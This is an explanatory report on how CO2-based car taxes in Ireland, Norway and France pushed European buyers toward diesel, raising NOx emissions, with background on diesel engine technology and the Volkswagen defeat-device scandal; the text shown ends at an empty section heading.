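# CO2-based car taxes, Europe's diesel boom and the Volkswagen emissions scandal

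## How diesel and petrol cars differ, and how both are tested and taxed

From the late 1990s, European governments cut taxes on cars that emitted little carbon dioxide (CO2), the main greenhouse gas, in an official laboratory test. They also paid rebates to some buyers of these cars, and in 2009 the European Union (EU) set binding CO2 targets for carmakers. Diesel cars score well on CO2 but tend to emit more nitrogen oxides (NOx) than petrol cars. These gases, NO and NO2, harm the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking American emission rules. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), the company then admitted that 11 million of its diesel vehicles contained a "defeat device", in this case software that detected the laboratory test and turned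 the NOx controls down outside it.

Diesel's share of new cars in Europe rose from about 23% in 1994 to above 50% in 2006, according to *Estimated Cost of Emission Reduction Technologies for Light-Duty Vehicles* (Posada Sanchez, Bandivadekar and German, 2012). France's rebate scheme began only in 2008 and the EU's binding targets in 2009, so neither can explain that rise. In the United States, diesels never exceeded a few percent of sales.

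### Why a diesel burns less fuel

A petrol engine mixes fuel with air and lights the mixture with a spark. A diesel engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite fuel without a spark, and injects the fuel late in the compression stroke. The US National Research Council's *Assessment of Fuel Economy Technologies for Light-Duty Vehicles* (2011) attributes the diesel's efficiency to three consequences of this design.

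The most familiar reason diesels are more efficient is their higher compression. A diesel engine squeezes its air to between a sixteenth and an eighteenth of its volume, and a petrol engine to between a ninth and an eleventh. The larger expansion afterwards extracts more work from the same heat, though friction offsets some of the gain. Petrol engines also lose energy at the throttle. They need air and fuel in a fixed proportion, so when the driver wants little power, a flap has to restrict the air, and the engine wastes energy drawing air past it. A diesel takes in air freely and varies only the fuel, so it usually runs "lean", with more air than the fuel requires, and lean mixtures expand more efficiently.

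The committee compared 2009 European models sold with either a diesel or a petrol engine, using only pairs whose acceleration times were within 5% of each other. The diesels used about 25% less fuel in the official test. The committee put their CO2 saving lower, at about 15%, because a litre of diesel contains about 11% more energy than a litre of petrol and releases more CO2 when it burns. Simulations for the US government gave 23%, but they also assumed a better gearbox and more efficient accessories for the diesel. For otherwise similar cars, 15–20% is a reasonable estimate.

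### Why the same combustion makes NOx

Air is mostly nitrogen, which combines with oxygen in a hot enough flame to form NOx. Hotter flames produce more of it. Diesel fuel burns at the edge of the spray, where fuel and air mix in close to ideal proportions and the temperature is very high. Nearby pockets with too little air for the fuel produce soot.

Petrol engines also produce NOx, but a three-way catalyst removes nearly all of it. The catalyst uses carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in the exhaust to strip the oxygen from the NOx. This works only if the engine keeps air and fuel in exact balance, so that hardly any free oxygen is left. Posada Sanchez and colleagues report that the latest systems, once warm, cut NOx, carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by more than 99%. Diesel exhaust contains a lot of free oxygen, so the carbon monoxide and fuel react with that instead, and the NOx passes through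 unchanged.

The lean mixture that saves fuel therefore also rules out the cheap remedy. Injection timing creates a second conflict. Injecting the fuel earlier raises the pressure and temperature in the cylinder, which improves efficiency and reduces soot but increases NOx. Injecting it later has the opposite effect. Tuning a diesel for a low CO2 figure thus tends to raise its NOx, unless another device controls the NOx.

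### Three remedies and their price

The cheapest such device is exhaust gas recirculation. A valve returns part of the exhaust to the cylinders, where it dilutes the fresh air and lowers the combustion temperature. Yang, Franco and colleagues estimated its cost at $142 to $160 per car in *NOx control technologies for Euro 6 diesel passenger cars* (2015). It has no fluid to refill. But too much recirculated gas causes soot, and deposits foul the cooler. The harder the engine works, the less recirculated gas it can take, so NOx rises under heavy load. There is also some trade-off with fuel economy.

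A NOx trap treats the exhaust after it has left the engine. Its barium or potassium coating stores NOx but fills quickly, so every 30 to 60 seconds the engine has to run on a fuel-rich mixture for 10 to 15 seconds to release the NOx and convert it to nitrogen. This raises fuel use by around 2% in engines above two litres. Sulphur also clogs the coating, and clearing it requires temperatures of about 650 °C and more fuel. The trap costs about $320 for a small engine and $509 for a large one, since bigger engines need more platinum and similar metals. An aged trap removes roughly 70% of the NOx, and long motorway or uphill drives can overwhelm it.

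Urea injection, or selective catalytic reduction, removes more NOx: 85 to 93%, according to the National Research Council. A pump sprays a solution of urea and water, sold as AdBlue, into the hot exhaust. The urea breaks down into ammonia, which reacts with NOx on a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. The engine needs no fuel-rich spells, and its makers can tune it for efficiency and let the catalyst remove the extra NOx. The system costs $418 to $494, but upkeep is the bigger drawback. The car needs a second tank, which the owner or garage has to fill, and the fluid freezes in cold weather. The exhaust must also reach at least 180 °C to vaporise the urea, but a diesel car's exhaust usually stays below 200 °C in town. American regulators worried that drivers would let the tank run dry. They approved the system after carmakers agreed to limit the engine to a small number of restarts, for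 example 20, once the fluid was running out.

Many cars combine recirculation with either a trap or urea. Price helps explain which one, since a trap is cheaper on a small engine and urea is slightly cheaper on a large one. In 2014, 95% of diesels below 1.5 litres that met the newest standard had traps. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, estimated that taking a 1.5-litre engine from no emission controls to the strictest European standard cost a total of about $360 for petrol and $1,400 for diesel.

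Fitting a car with NOx controls does not guarantee that they work well. The German automobile club ADAC ran 32 new diesels on rollers, first through the official test and then through a somewhat more realistic one, and Yang and colleagues analysed the results. All but one met the limit in the official test. In the second test, average NOx was 2.3 times as high for the cars with recirculation alone, 2.8 times for those with urea injection and 8 times for those with traps. One car with a trap emitted 1,167 mg/km, about 15 times the limit. The sample is small, with only five cars relying on recirculation alone, but the cars started the second test with warm engines, which should if anything have helped their catalysts. A few manufacturers did well in both tests. Yang and colleagues concluded that others had concentrated on the official test and neglected ordinary driving.

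### What the law allowed

European NOx limits for cars come in numbered stages. Euro 3 and Euro 4 are in the European Union's *Directive 98/69/EC* (1998), and Euro 5 and Euro 6 are in its *Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* (2007). *Emission limit values for different vehicle types in Europe*, from Defra, the British environment ministry, also lists the Euro 3 and Euro 4 limits. The American limit is in *Emission standards for light-duty vehicles, light-duty trucks and medium-duty passenger vehicles*, part of the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations.

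| Standard | In force for all new cars | Diesel NOx (mg/km) | Petrol NOx (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 3 | January 2001 | 500 | 150 |
| Euro 4 | January 2006 | 250 | 80 |
| Euro 5 | January 2011 | 180 | 60 |
| Euro 6 | September 2015 | 80 | 60 |
| US Tier 2 (fleet average) | phased in, model years 2004–2007 | about 43 | about 43 |

For fifteen years, a European diesel could legally emit at least three times as much NOx as a petrol car. The American rules applied the same limits to every fuel. They were a little more flexible than the table suggests, because a manufacturer could certify a model in a dirtier class, with a limit of up to about 124 mg/km after 2006, if its cleaner models brought its average down to 43 mg/km. Most diesels sold in the United States met the 43 mg/km class, which had a tighter limit of about 31 mg/km for a car's first 50,000 miles. In the American test, the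 car also changes speed more often and its engine works somewhat harder.

European lawmakers made this allowance knowingly. The preamble to the 2007 regulation calls for a considerable cut in diesel NOx without forcing anyone to give up diesel's lower fuel consumption. Most diesels could meet Euro 5 with better combustion and exhaust gas recirculation, and needed a NOx trap or urea injection only for Euro 6. Carmakers needed such equipment years earlier to sell diesels in America.

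The 2009 Volkswagen Jetta diesel, which had a NOx trap, turned out to have a defeat device, so it is not evidence of how much extra fuel a diesel would need to meet the American NOx limit honestly. Before this was known, the National Research Council had cited the car as evidence that a diesel could meet the limit and keep its fuel advantage.

### Type approval and the test cycle

Before selling a new model in the EU, a carmaker must obtain type approval, an official certificate that the design meets the rules. National authorities grant it, and one member state's certificate is valid in all the others. The authorities usually leave the testing to technical services they accredit, which may work on the carmaker's own premises, according to the European Court of Auditors.

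Until 2017 the emissions part of type approval used the New European Driving Cycle, or NEDC. The car's driven wheels sat on rollers while a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds, first an urban part and then a faster one. Instruments collected the exhaust, and the mass of each gas divided by the distance gave its official figure in grams per kilometre. The distance was always 11.007 km, according to the NAEI, the British emissions inventory. Until Euro 3 the engine idled for 40 seconds before collection began, so the test missed the high emissions just after a cold start. From Euro 3 on, collection began when the engine started.

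A fixed schedule makes results comparable between cars and between laboratories. But the results are a poor guide to emissions on the road, because the NEDC demands little of the engine and holds nearly steady speeds for long stretches. The cycle dates from the 1980s, according to the RAC's British motoring guide *Real-world driving emissions tests*. The 2007 regulation required the European Commission to keep the cycle under review and to consider portable equipment that measures exhaust on the road, but a replacement took another ten years.

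### Four ways to reward a low CO2 figure

A car's official CO2 figure affects both buyers and carmakers financially. A CO2-based registration tax is paid once, when a new car is registered, and rises with the car's grams of CO2 per kilometre. An annual tax can use the same figure but spreads the cost over the years of ownership. A feebate, in French *bonus-malus*, pays a rebate to the buyer of a low-CO2 car and charges a fee to the buyer of a high-CO2 one. A fleet target applies to the manufacturer. It limits the average official CO2 figure of all the new cars a company sells in a year, so the company can still sell high-CO2 models if it sells enough low-CO2 ones.

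Wappelhorst, Mock and Yang (2018), in *Using vehicle taxation policy to lower transport emissions*, surveyed 32 European countries and found a registration tax in 25 and an annual tax in 26, though not all depended on CO2. They judged that taxes paid at purchase influence buyers more than annual ones. Over four years, a zero-emission car's tax advantage over one emitting 200 g/km was about €6,000 in Germany and almost €40,000 in Norway. Many governments also taxed diesel fuel less than petrol, which favoured diesels regardless of how the cars themselves were taxed.

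### Neglected harm and gaming

CO2 and NOx were measured in the same test cycle but governed by separate laws. The NOx rules set a limit, so diesels emitting 80 mg/km and 40 mg/km both passed Euro 6, and the the cleaner car's maker gained nothing extra. CO2 taxes and targets, by contrast, continued to reward lower figures. Governments could have taxed NOx as well, since both the 1998 directive and the 2007 regulation allowed them to include pollutants in their car taxes. They could also subsidise cars that met a coming NOx limit early, but the subsidy could not exceed the cost of the extra equipment and had to stop once the limit became compulsory.

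When a tax, a target or an approval depends on a single figure, that figure is the rewarded measure, and rewarding it can go wrong in two ways. One is neglected harm, where people improve the measure honestly but something it leaves out gets worse. Suppose that in 2012 a CO2 tax leads a buyer to choose a diesel over a similar petrol car, and each car emits exactly its legal limit of NOx. Choosing the diesel cuts CO2 by 15% or more but triples NOx, from 60 to 180 mg/km, without any cheating.

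The other is gaming, which means improving the measured figure without improving what it is meant to represent. Volkswagen's software did this by keeping NOx emissions low during laboratory tests but not on the road. Gaming can also be legal. The campaign group Transport & Environment, citing a European Environment Agency study, reported that flexibilities in the test rules let carmakers obtain artificially low readings. These flexibilities are one reason the gap between official and on-road CO2 figures grew.

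The test and the tax needed separate fixes. A more realistic NOx test would have exposed Volkswagen's cars, but the tax would still have ignored NOx. Taxing NOx as well as CO2 would have corrected that, but it would also have increased the financial reward for a falsely low NOx reading.

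## Ireland and Norway move their car taxes to CO2

Norway reformed its car tax in January 2007, and Ireland followed in July 2008. Both governments had taxed cars partly by engine size, which they replaced with the official CO2 figure. Neither reform included NOx. Because neither country makes cars, a sudden change in sales there mostly reflects buyers choosing differently among models designed for other markets. Each reform began on a fixed date, so researchers can compare sales before and after it.

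### Ireland's seven bands

Irish buyers pay a registration tax, set as a percentage of the car's selling price, and an annual motor tax. Before the reform, both rose with engine size. The registration tax was 22.5%, 25% or 30%, and the annual tax ran from about €165 to €1,150 across the engine classes used by Hennessy and Tol (2010) in *The Impact of Tax Reform on New Car Purchases in Ireland*. From 1 July 2008, both taxes on newly registered cars depended on seven CO2 bands. Petrov and Ryan (2019) list the original rates and the later increases in *Vehicle Tax Design and Car Purchase Choices*. Some 2013 rates are given as ranges because the government split bands A and B into smaller steps that year.

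| Band | Official CO2 (g/km) | Registration tax, July 2008 | Annual tax, July 2008 | Annual tax, 2012 | Registration tax, 2013 | Annual tax, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 120 | 14% | €100 | €160 | 14–17% | €120–200 |
| B | 121–140 | 16% | €150 | €225 | 18–19% | €270–280 |
| C | 141–155 | 20% | €290 | €330 | 23% | €390 |
| D | 156–170 | 24% | €430 | €481 | 27% | €570 |
| E | 171–190 | 28% | €600 | €677 | 30% | €750 |
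| F | 191–225 | 32% | €1,000 | €1,129 | 34% | €1,200 |
| G | over 225 | 36% | €2,000 | €2,258 | 36% | €2,350 |

Hennessy and Tol illustrate the effect on diesels by comparing a diesel and a petrol car in the same middle engine class. Under the old system, the owner of either car paid 25% at registration and €343 a year. The new system put the diesel in band B and the petrol car in band D. By 2009 the rates were 16% and €156 a year for the diesel, and 24% and €447 a year for the petrol car. If each car sold for €20,000, the diesel's owner paid €1,600 less tax at purchase and €291 less every year. Britain also based its annual tax on CO2, but the maximum was £405 and Britain had no registration tax of this kind.

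The average CO2 figure of new cars rose sharply in June 2008, as people hurried to register high-CO2 cars under the old rules, then dropped by about 35 g/km in July. Petrov and Ryan put the diesel share just after the reform at about 80%. Many petrol buyers had already bought in June, so the July figures probably exaggerate the change. Official statistics cited by Hennessy and Tol show the diesel share rising from 25% before the reform to 57% by 2010.

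Cars in bands A and B went from 17% of sales in 2007 to about 90% in 2011. From January 2010 to June 2011, a scrappage scheme took up to €1,500 off the registration tax for anyone who traded in a car at least ten years old for a new one in band A or B. Revenue from the registration tax fell by 71% between 2007 and 2011. A deep recession explains much of the fall, since new car sales more than halved between 2007 and 2010, but the government also blamed the popularity of low-CO2 cars. In 2012 it raised the annual tax by 54% in band A and 44% in band B.

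### What the models predicted

Giblin and McNabola modelled the reform in advance, using a car choice model that consultants had built for the European Commission. They expected it to cut CO2 by 3.6–3.8% and tax revenue by €191 million a year, according to a summary by IEMA (2009), a professional body for environmental managers. Their forecast that diesel's market share would rise by only 6%, reported by Hennessy and Tol, was much too low. They also expected buyers to choose smaller cars. In *Impact of an emissions-based car tax policy on CO2 emissions*, O'Riordan, Rogan and colleagues (2021) found no such shift in the sales data; Irish buyers had instead lowered their cars' CO2 figures by changing fuel.

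Hennessy and Tol came much closer with a simpler model. A diesel costs more to buy but less to run, so it pays off only for people who drive far enough. The break-even distance is:

annual distance = (extra purchase cost per year + extra annual tax) ÷ fuel cost saved per kilometre

Lower taxes on diesels shorten the distance at which a diesel starts to pay off. Hennessy and Tol calculated this distance for nine engine sizes before and after the reform. They then used odometer readings to count how many Irish drivers exceeded it, and assumed that all of them would buy a diesel. For engines of 1,401–1,500 cc, the break-even distance fell from 21,200 km a year to 9,700 km, and the predicted diesel share rose from 26% to 90%. For engines under 1,000 cc, the distance stayed near 51,000 km and the predicted diesel share was zero. Across all sizes, the predicted diesel share rose from 25% to 58%.

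That is almost exactly what happened, but Hennessy and Tol published the figure in July 2010, two years after the reform, when sales data already showed 57%. The match still supports their explanation, because they had fitted the model to 2007 market shares, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have foreseen the shift.

Their model also suggests that the annual tax did more than the registration tax to move buyers to diesel, although the registration tax mattered more for engines above two litres. Wappelhorst and colleagues instead judged that taxes at purchase influence buyers most. The model assumes that buyers add up every future cost correctly, which may explain the disagreement. Buyers who think little about future bills would respond more to the registration tax. Ireland changed both taxes on the same day, so it is hard to tell from its sales figures which tax had the larger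 effect.

Hennessy and Tol expected little benefit for the climate. They estimated that annual CO2 emissions from private cars would fall by about 0.1 million tonnes, out of roughly 6 million, and by less if lower running costs led people to drive more.

### Ireland compared with Britain

New cars were becoming more efficient throughout Europe, so a simple comparison of Irish sales before and after July 2008 overstates the reform's effect. Petrov and Ryan instead used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the United Kingdom from the change in Ireland over the same years and attributing the remainder to Irish policy. This works if the two countries would have followed parallel trends without the reform. Their CO2 figures had done so before 2008, drivers in both countries drive on the left and buy much the same models, and British car taxes changed little between 2001 and 2017.

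The reform lowered the average official CO2 figure of new Irish cars by 8 to 11 g/km, according to their estimates. An earlier study by Rogan and colleagues had found that the average fell by 13% in the first year, or about 22 g/km, to 145 g/km. Perhaps half of that fall would therefore have happened without the reform.

Petrov and Ryan estimated the reform's effect on diesel's share of new cars using records of 49 million cars registered between 1998 and 2017, of which 2.9 million were Irish. In their simplest calculation, the reform raised that share by 29 percentage points. When they estimated the later tax changes and the scrappage scheme separately, the original reform accounted for 18 to 26 points. The 2012 increase in the annual tax raised the diesel share by a further 4 to 10 points, even though it fell most heavily on the low-CO2 bands where diesels were common. Petrov and Ryan suggest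 that the increase reminded buyers how much they could save by choosing a car in those bands.

The British comparison has weaknesses. Diesel had been gaining ground slightly faster in Britain than in Ireland since 2001, which probably makes the Irish effect look too small. When Petrov and Ryan allowed each country its own trend, their estimate rose from 24 to 26 points. Britain had also taxed cars by CO2 since 2001, so the comparison is with a milder CO2 tax rather than with no CO2 tax. And with only one comparison country, anything else that affected Irish buyers differently after 2008, such as the severity of the recession, could be mistaken for an effect of the tax. Petrov and Ryan warn that their CO2 results look more precise than they are.

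Diesel fuel was also cheaper. In *Climate Action and Tax* (2020), Ireland's Department of Finance calculated that the lower duty on diesel saved the owners of a typical diesel car more than €2,100 over its life. The lower duty helped make diesels attractive, but it cannot explain a jump in July 2008 because it was already in place.

### The CO2 saved

A tax on new cars changes the whole fleet slowly, as old cars leave the road. O'Riordan and colleagues therefore modelled every private car in Ireland from 2001 to 2018. For each combination of fuel, engine size and age, they multiplied the number of cars by the distance driven, the fuel used per kilometre and the CO2 emitted per litre, then corrected for cars using more fuel on the road than in laboratory tests. To estimate what would have happened without the reform, they assumed Irish sales would have continued to follow EU trends as closely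 as they had before 2008.

In the 2021 working paper they estimated that the reform saved 1.6 million tonnes of CO2 between 2008 and 2018, at a cost of €684 in lost tax revenue per tonne. But the EU trends they used as a baseline included countries that had introduced their own CO2-based car taxes, so the baseline already contained part of the effect they wanted to measure. The journal article, *Impact of an emissions-based car tax policy on CO2 emissions* (2023), uses only EU countries without such taxes. It puts the saving at 1.2 million tonnes and the cost at €1,500 to €2,220 per tonne. Without the reform, private cars would have emitted 4.4% more CO2 in 2018, and the annual tax would have raised €1.1 billion instead of €0.77 billion.

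These costs are far above the price of an EU emission permit, which was about €15 per tonne in 2010. Hennessy and Tol, who also calculated costs in the thousands of euros, explain that the comparison is misleading because motorists kept the money the Irish treasury lost, so it was not a cost to the country as a whole.

### NOx against what would have happened

Leinert, Daly and colleagues (2013), in *Co-benefits? Not always*, studied how the switch to diesel would affect NOx emissions. They used a model of the Irish car fleet and COPERT, a model that converts traffic into emissions, to project NOx up to 2020 with and without the tax reform. NOx fell in every scenario, but projected emissions for 2020 were 28% higher with the reform than without it.

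The reform did not make Irish cars emit more NOx in 2020 than in 2008. Suppose that NOx would have fallen from 100 units to 50 without the reform. An excess of 28% would leave it at 64, still well below the starting point. The harm is the extra 14 units that people breathed. Someone looking only at national totals would see air pollution from cars falling and could easily conclude that the tax had done no damage.

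According to O'Riordan and colleagues' working paper, Irish cars emitted 1.7% more CO2 in 2018 than in 2008, because people drove more as the economy recovered, but the increase would have been 3.9% without the reform. The reform also slowed the fall in NOx emissions.

The 28% excess is a projection that Leinert and colleagues made two years before the Volkswagen scandal. If their model assumed cleaner diesels than Irish drivers actually bought, the true excess was larger. Their expected CO2 saving of 7% in 2020 came from earlier work and is more than O’Riordan and colleagues later found for 2018.

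In *An assessment of the social costs and benefits of vehicle tax reform in Ireland*, Ryan, Kelly and colleagues (2019) compared the two effects in monetary terms and found that the reform improved the fuel economy of new cars, but that the spread of diesels reduced the overall benefit. Between 2009 and 2017, the costs to society exceeded the benefits by more than €750 million, as reported in *Towards green growth*, a chapter of a review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Most of this net cost came from the possible health effects of diesel exhaust in densely populated areas.

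The €750 million figure is uncertain because it depends on the price put on pollution, and estimates of that price differ widely. Irish government guidance values the damage from a kilogram of NOx at about €5.70, while a European study cited by the OECD puts it at €10.10 in rural Ireland and €17.60 in Irish cities. The figure also covers fine particles. Even so, it shows that a reform can meet its CO2 aim and still leave a country worse off.

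### Norway's reform

Norway taxes new cars much more heavily than Ireland does. Its registration tax made up about half of a car's retail price. The tax rose with weight, power and engine size until January 2007, when the government replaced the engine size part with a charge on CO2. In 2012 prices, the rates were about NOK 45 per gram up to 120 g/km, NOK 212 per gram from 120 to 140 g/km, NOK 558 from 140 to 180 g/km and NOK 1,562 above that (Ciccone 2018, *Environmental effects of a vehicle tax reform*). The CO2 charge was therefore about NOK 9,600 for a car emitting 140 g/km and about NOK 32,000 for one emitting 180 g/km.

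Norway's reform favoured diesels because they had larger engines than comparable petrol cars but lower CO2 figures. Diesels were also heavier and more powerful, and their average registration tax was still higher than that of petrol cars after the reform. But the difference fell from NOK 56,000 in 2006 to NOK 32,000 in 2007, which was enough to change the market.

Ciccone also used difference-in-differences, but compared the reform period with earlier Norwegian years instead of another country. Ciccone measured the change in average CO2 from January–September 2006 to April–December 2007, then subtracted the change between the same months of 2004 and 2005, when there was no reform. Ciccone left out October 2006 to March 2007 because the government announced its plan in October and buyers rushed to register high-CO2 cars before the new year. Average CO2 fell by 12.6 g/km across the reform and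 by 5.2 g/km in the earlier period, so the reform accounts for about 7.4 g/km of the fall.

The diesel share rose by about 30 percentage points across the reform, compared with 10 points in the earlier period. Ciccone's estimates of the reform's effect range from 19 to 21 points, and they barely change when the second period begins a month or more later. The share of cars emitting more than 180 g/km fell by 12 points. The reform changed which cars people bought but had no measurable effect on total sales, which rose under the French rebate scheme. The average engine grew by 47 cc, presumably because many buyers moved to diesel.

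The similar figures for Ireland and Norway are reassuring because they come from two teams that used different comparisons. But Ciccone measured only the first year. Norway's diesel share had already risen from 28% in 2004 to 39% in 2005 and 48% in 2006. It then jumped to 74% in 2007 and stayed at 73% for the next two years. If it had instead kept growing by ten points a year from 2006, it would have passed 73% in 2009 without any reform. Growth might well have slowed before then, but the tax may have brought forward a switch that many Norwegians would have made anyway.

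Ciccone lacked the data to estimate the reform's effect on NOx, but Norway's official estimates for all passenger cars show the same pattern as the Irish projection. From 2003 to 2011, NOx from diesel cars rose from 2,500 to 9,600 tonnes, while NOx from petrol cars fell from 15,200 to 5,400 tonnes. The total fell from 17,700 to 15,000 tonnes, and would probably have fallen further without the extra diesels. Total CO2 from cars rose by 5% over the same period, as Norwegians bought more cars and drove more.

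### Adding NOx to the tax

Both governments eventually taxed NOx as well. Norway was first, adding a NOx component to its registration tax in 2013, according to Ciccone, who left its effect for later research. The OECD found that Norway's charges over a car's lifetime were lower than Ireland's.

In January 2019, Ireland introduced a 1% surcharge on the registration of diesel cars, regardless of how much they polluted. A year later it replaced this with a charge based on each car's official NOx figure, whatever its fuel. In a parliamentary answer (Oireachtas, 2021), the finance minister said the aim was to recognise the harm done by exhaust gases other than CO2.

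VRT.ie's *VRT in Budget 2020* lists the original rates as €5 for each mg/km up to 60, €15 for each of the next 20, and €25 for each one above 80. In 2021 the government lowered the first threshold to 40 mg/km, and *Calculating Vehicle Registration Tax (VRT)*, a guide by Revenue, the Irish tax authority, still lists the rates with that threshold. The charges below follow from these rates. The average of 43 mg/km comes from CompleteCar's *New NOx tax designed to curb imports*.

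| Car | Official NOx (mg/km) | Charge in 2020 | Charge from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average car | 43 | €215 | €245 |
| Diesel at the Euro 6 limit | 80 | €600 | €800 |
| Diesel at the Euro 5 limit | 180 | €3,100 | €3,300 |

The charge falls mainly on older diesels. It applies to used cars when they first enter the country. These imports, mostly from Britain, made up about 41% of cars registered for the first time in 2017. For a car that covers 200,000 km, €25 per mg/km works out at €125 per kilogram of NOx, many times any of the damage estimates above. The OECD recommended that Ireland reconsider whether the charge reflects the real cost of the pollution, especially for high-emitting cars. The €125 figure holds only if cars emit as much on the road as in the test. If a diesel emits five times its official figure, the charge comes to only €25 per kilogram.

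There is little evidence so far of what the charge has achieved. Between 2019 and 2020 the diesel share of new cars fell from 46.3% to 43.6%, which the OECD took as an early sign that the charge was working. But petrol's share fell by more, from 41.2% to 37.5%, while hybrids and electric cars gained six percentage points. A charge that falls mostly on diesels should have reduced petrol's share less than diesel's. The pandemic also disrupted sales that year, and diesel had already lost much of its market before the charge began.

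In 2023 the government told the Oireachtas that the registration tax was clearly encouraging greener cars. It cited a fall in the average CO2 figure, from 135.6 g/km in 2020 to about 111 g/km in 2022, but no fall in NOx. According to Revenue's report for 2024, diesel registrations have declined in recent years, and electric and hybrid cars made up 46% of new registrations. But the government overhauled the CO2 rates in January 2021, a year after introducing the NOx charge, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the decline in diesel registrations the NOx charge caused.

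## France's bonus-malus of 2008

Ireland and Norway charged buyers of low-CO2 cars less tax, but France paid them. In January 2008 it introduced a feebate, the *bonus-malus*, which gave buyers of low-CO2 cars up to €1,000, or more for an electric car, and charged buyers of high-CO2 cars up to €2,600. The government expected the fees to cover the rebates, but the scheme lost about €294 million in its first year. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether it reduced CO2 emissions.

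The policy came out of environmental talks that the new president convened in autumn 2007. Ministers presented it on 25 October, and it was fully in force about ten weeks later. In that time carmakers could change their prices but not their cars, so the shift in 2008 sales mostly reflects buyers' choices.

Mariton's (2009) report to the National Assembly, *l'évaluation des effets économiques du bonus-malus écologique*, listed three aims of the bonus-malus: to steer buyers towards low-CO2 cars, to encourage carmakers to develop them, and to get the oldest cars off the road. A new petrol or diesel car qualified for a rebate on its CO2 figure alone, although the fund that paid the rebates had "clean vehicles" in its name.

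### The schedule and a worked example

The rates below are the official 2008 rates. The market shares and average prices come from *The Environmental Effect of Green Taxation* (D'Haultfoeuille, Givord and Boutin, 2011).

| Official CO2 (g/km) | Rebate or fee, 2008 | Share of new cars, 2007 | Average price, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 60 | €5,000 rebate | none | – |
| 61–100 | €1,000 rebate | under 0.1% | €12,500 |
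| 101–120 | €700 rebate | 18.4% | €15,500 |
| 121–130 | €200 rebate | 10.2% | €19,000 |
| 131–160 | nothing | 45.4% | €19,000–23,000 |
| 161–165 | €200 fee | 3.2% | €23,500 |
| 166–200 | €750 fee | 15.9% | €29,000 |
| 201–250 | €1,600 fee | 5.0% | €40,000 |
| over 250 | €2,600 fee | 1.9% | €60,500 |

In practice the €5,000 rebate was for electric cars, which hardly anyone bought. Hybrids under 130 g/km qualified for a separate €2,000 rebate, according to *Green car market situation and policies* (2014) by the CCFA, the French carmakers' association. Buyers who scrapped a car more than 15 years old received another €300 if the new car carried no fee. The thresholds were due to fall by 5 g/km in 2010 and again in 2012.

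If a model's petrol version emitted 149 g/km of CO2 and its diesel version emitted 20% less, at 119 g/km, the diesel buyer got €700 and the petrol buyer got nothing. The Euro 4 limits then in force allowed the diesel to emit 250 mg/km of NOx and the petrol car only 80 mg/km, but the rebate did not take NOx into account.

The diesel's advantage depends heavily on where the thresholds fall. A diesel with a CO2 figure only 15% lower than the 149 g/km petrol car's would emit 127 g/km and earn €200. A diesel 20% lower than a 155 g/km petrol car would emit 124 g/km and also earn €200. The buyer of a 170 g/km petrol car paid a €750 fee, while the buyer of the equivalent diesel, at 136 g/km, paid nothing.

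These sums are smaller than the €1,600 that the diesel's owner saved at purchase in the Irish example.

### Bunching below the thresholds

A car emitting 121 g/km earned a bonus of €200, while one emitting 120 g/km earned €700. Over 200,000 km, the one-gram difference saves 0.2 tonnes of CO2, so the extra €500 came to €2,500 per tonne. Moving from 149 to 119 g/km saves six tonnes for €700, or about €117 per tonne. Under a stepped schedule, the government pays the most per tonne for the smallest improvements that cross a threshold.

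Buyers responded by moving to lower-emission bands. Cars in the 101–120 g/km band went from about 20% of sales at the end of 2007 to nearly 50% in early 2009, while the 166–200 g/km band fell from nearly 15% to 5%. Yet the average CO2 figure of new cars fell only about 5% below its earlier trend. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues plotted sales by CO2 figure for 2007 and 2008 and found that buyers had moved mainly to the highest-emitting models within the lower bands. Many had probably chosen a car at 120 g/km over one at 121 or 122.

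Carmakers' redesigns explain little of what happened in 2008. A modified car needs a new type approval, which takes several months, and D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues found no sudden change that year in the average CO2 figure of the models on offer. The ICCT's *Practical lessons in vehicle efficiency policy* puts much of the blame on carmakers, who quickly learned to design cars that would test just below a threshold, and that may well be true of later years. Some bunching below the thresholds also predated the scheme. Energy labels and a tax on company cars had used the same bands since May 2006, so carmakers already had reasons to aim for them.

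Choosing a car rated at 120 g/km, or designing one to reach that figure, is gaming only if the lower rating does not reflect lower emissions on the road. If the car really does emit a gram less per kilometre, the climate benefits, but by far less than the size of the rebate suggests.

### Why the scheme lost money

Parliament budgeted €483 million for bonuses in 2008, including €27 million for the scrapping bonus, and expected the fees to cover it. *Winners and Losers* (Durrmeyer, 2021) cites official figures that put the shortfall at €294 million in 2008 and €626 million in 2009. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues give €285 million for 2008.

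If market shares had stayed at their 2007 levels, rebates would have cost about €149 per car sold and fees would have brought in about €255. This left room for some change in what people bought, but every buyer who moved from the 166–200 g/km band to the 101–120 g/km band cost the state €1,450 in a lost fee of €750 and a new rebate of €700. Once the 101–120 g/km band reached half of all sales, its rebates alone cost €350 per car sold.

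According to the official evaluation that Durrmeyer cites, the forecasters had not allowed enough for rising fuel prices or the popularity of low-emission cars. Petrol cost 15% more in early 2008 than in the previous autumn, which, like the rebates, pushed buyers toward lower-emission cars. The ICCT adds that the forecasters did not foresee the effect of the steps, which let a car qualify for a much larger rebate with a very small cut in CO2.

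Mariton criticised the forecast of fee income but thought it was a mistake to aim for a balanced budget at all, arguing that such a scheme would have failed. The government nevertheless cut the rebates in 2010 and later made the steps smaller. In 2017 it replaced the stepped fees with a continuous scale, so that every gram between 126 and 190 g/km changed the fee.

The scheme's budget still did not balance. *Le bonus-malus écologique* (Conte, Dutronc-Postel and colleagues, 2026) reports a surplus of €375 million in 2018 and a deficit of €604 million in 2024. By 2024 only electric cars qualified for the rebate, and since December 2023 they had also had to pass a test of the CO2 emitted in making them. The government ended the state-funded rebate in July 2025.

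Conte and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the people who bought electric cars in 2022 and 2023 would have bought them without the rebate. The 2008 scheme had a similar weakness, since nearly 29% of buyers in 2007, before it began, had chosen cars that would have qualified for its rebate.

### Whether total CO2 rose or fell

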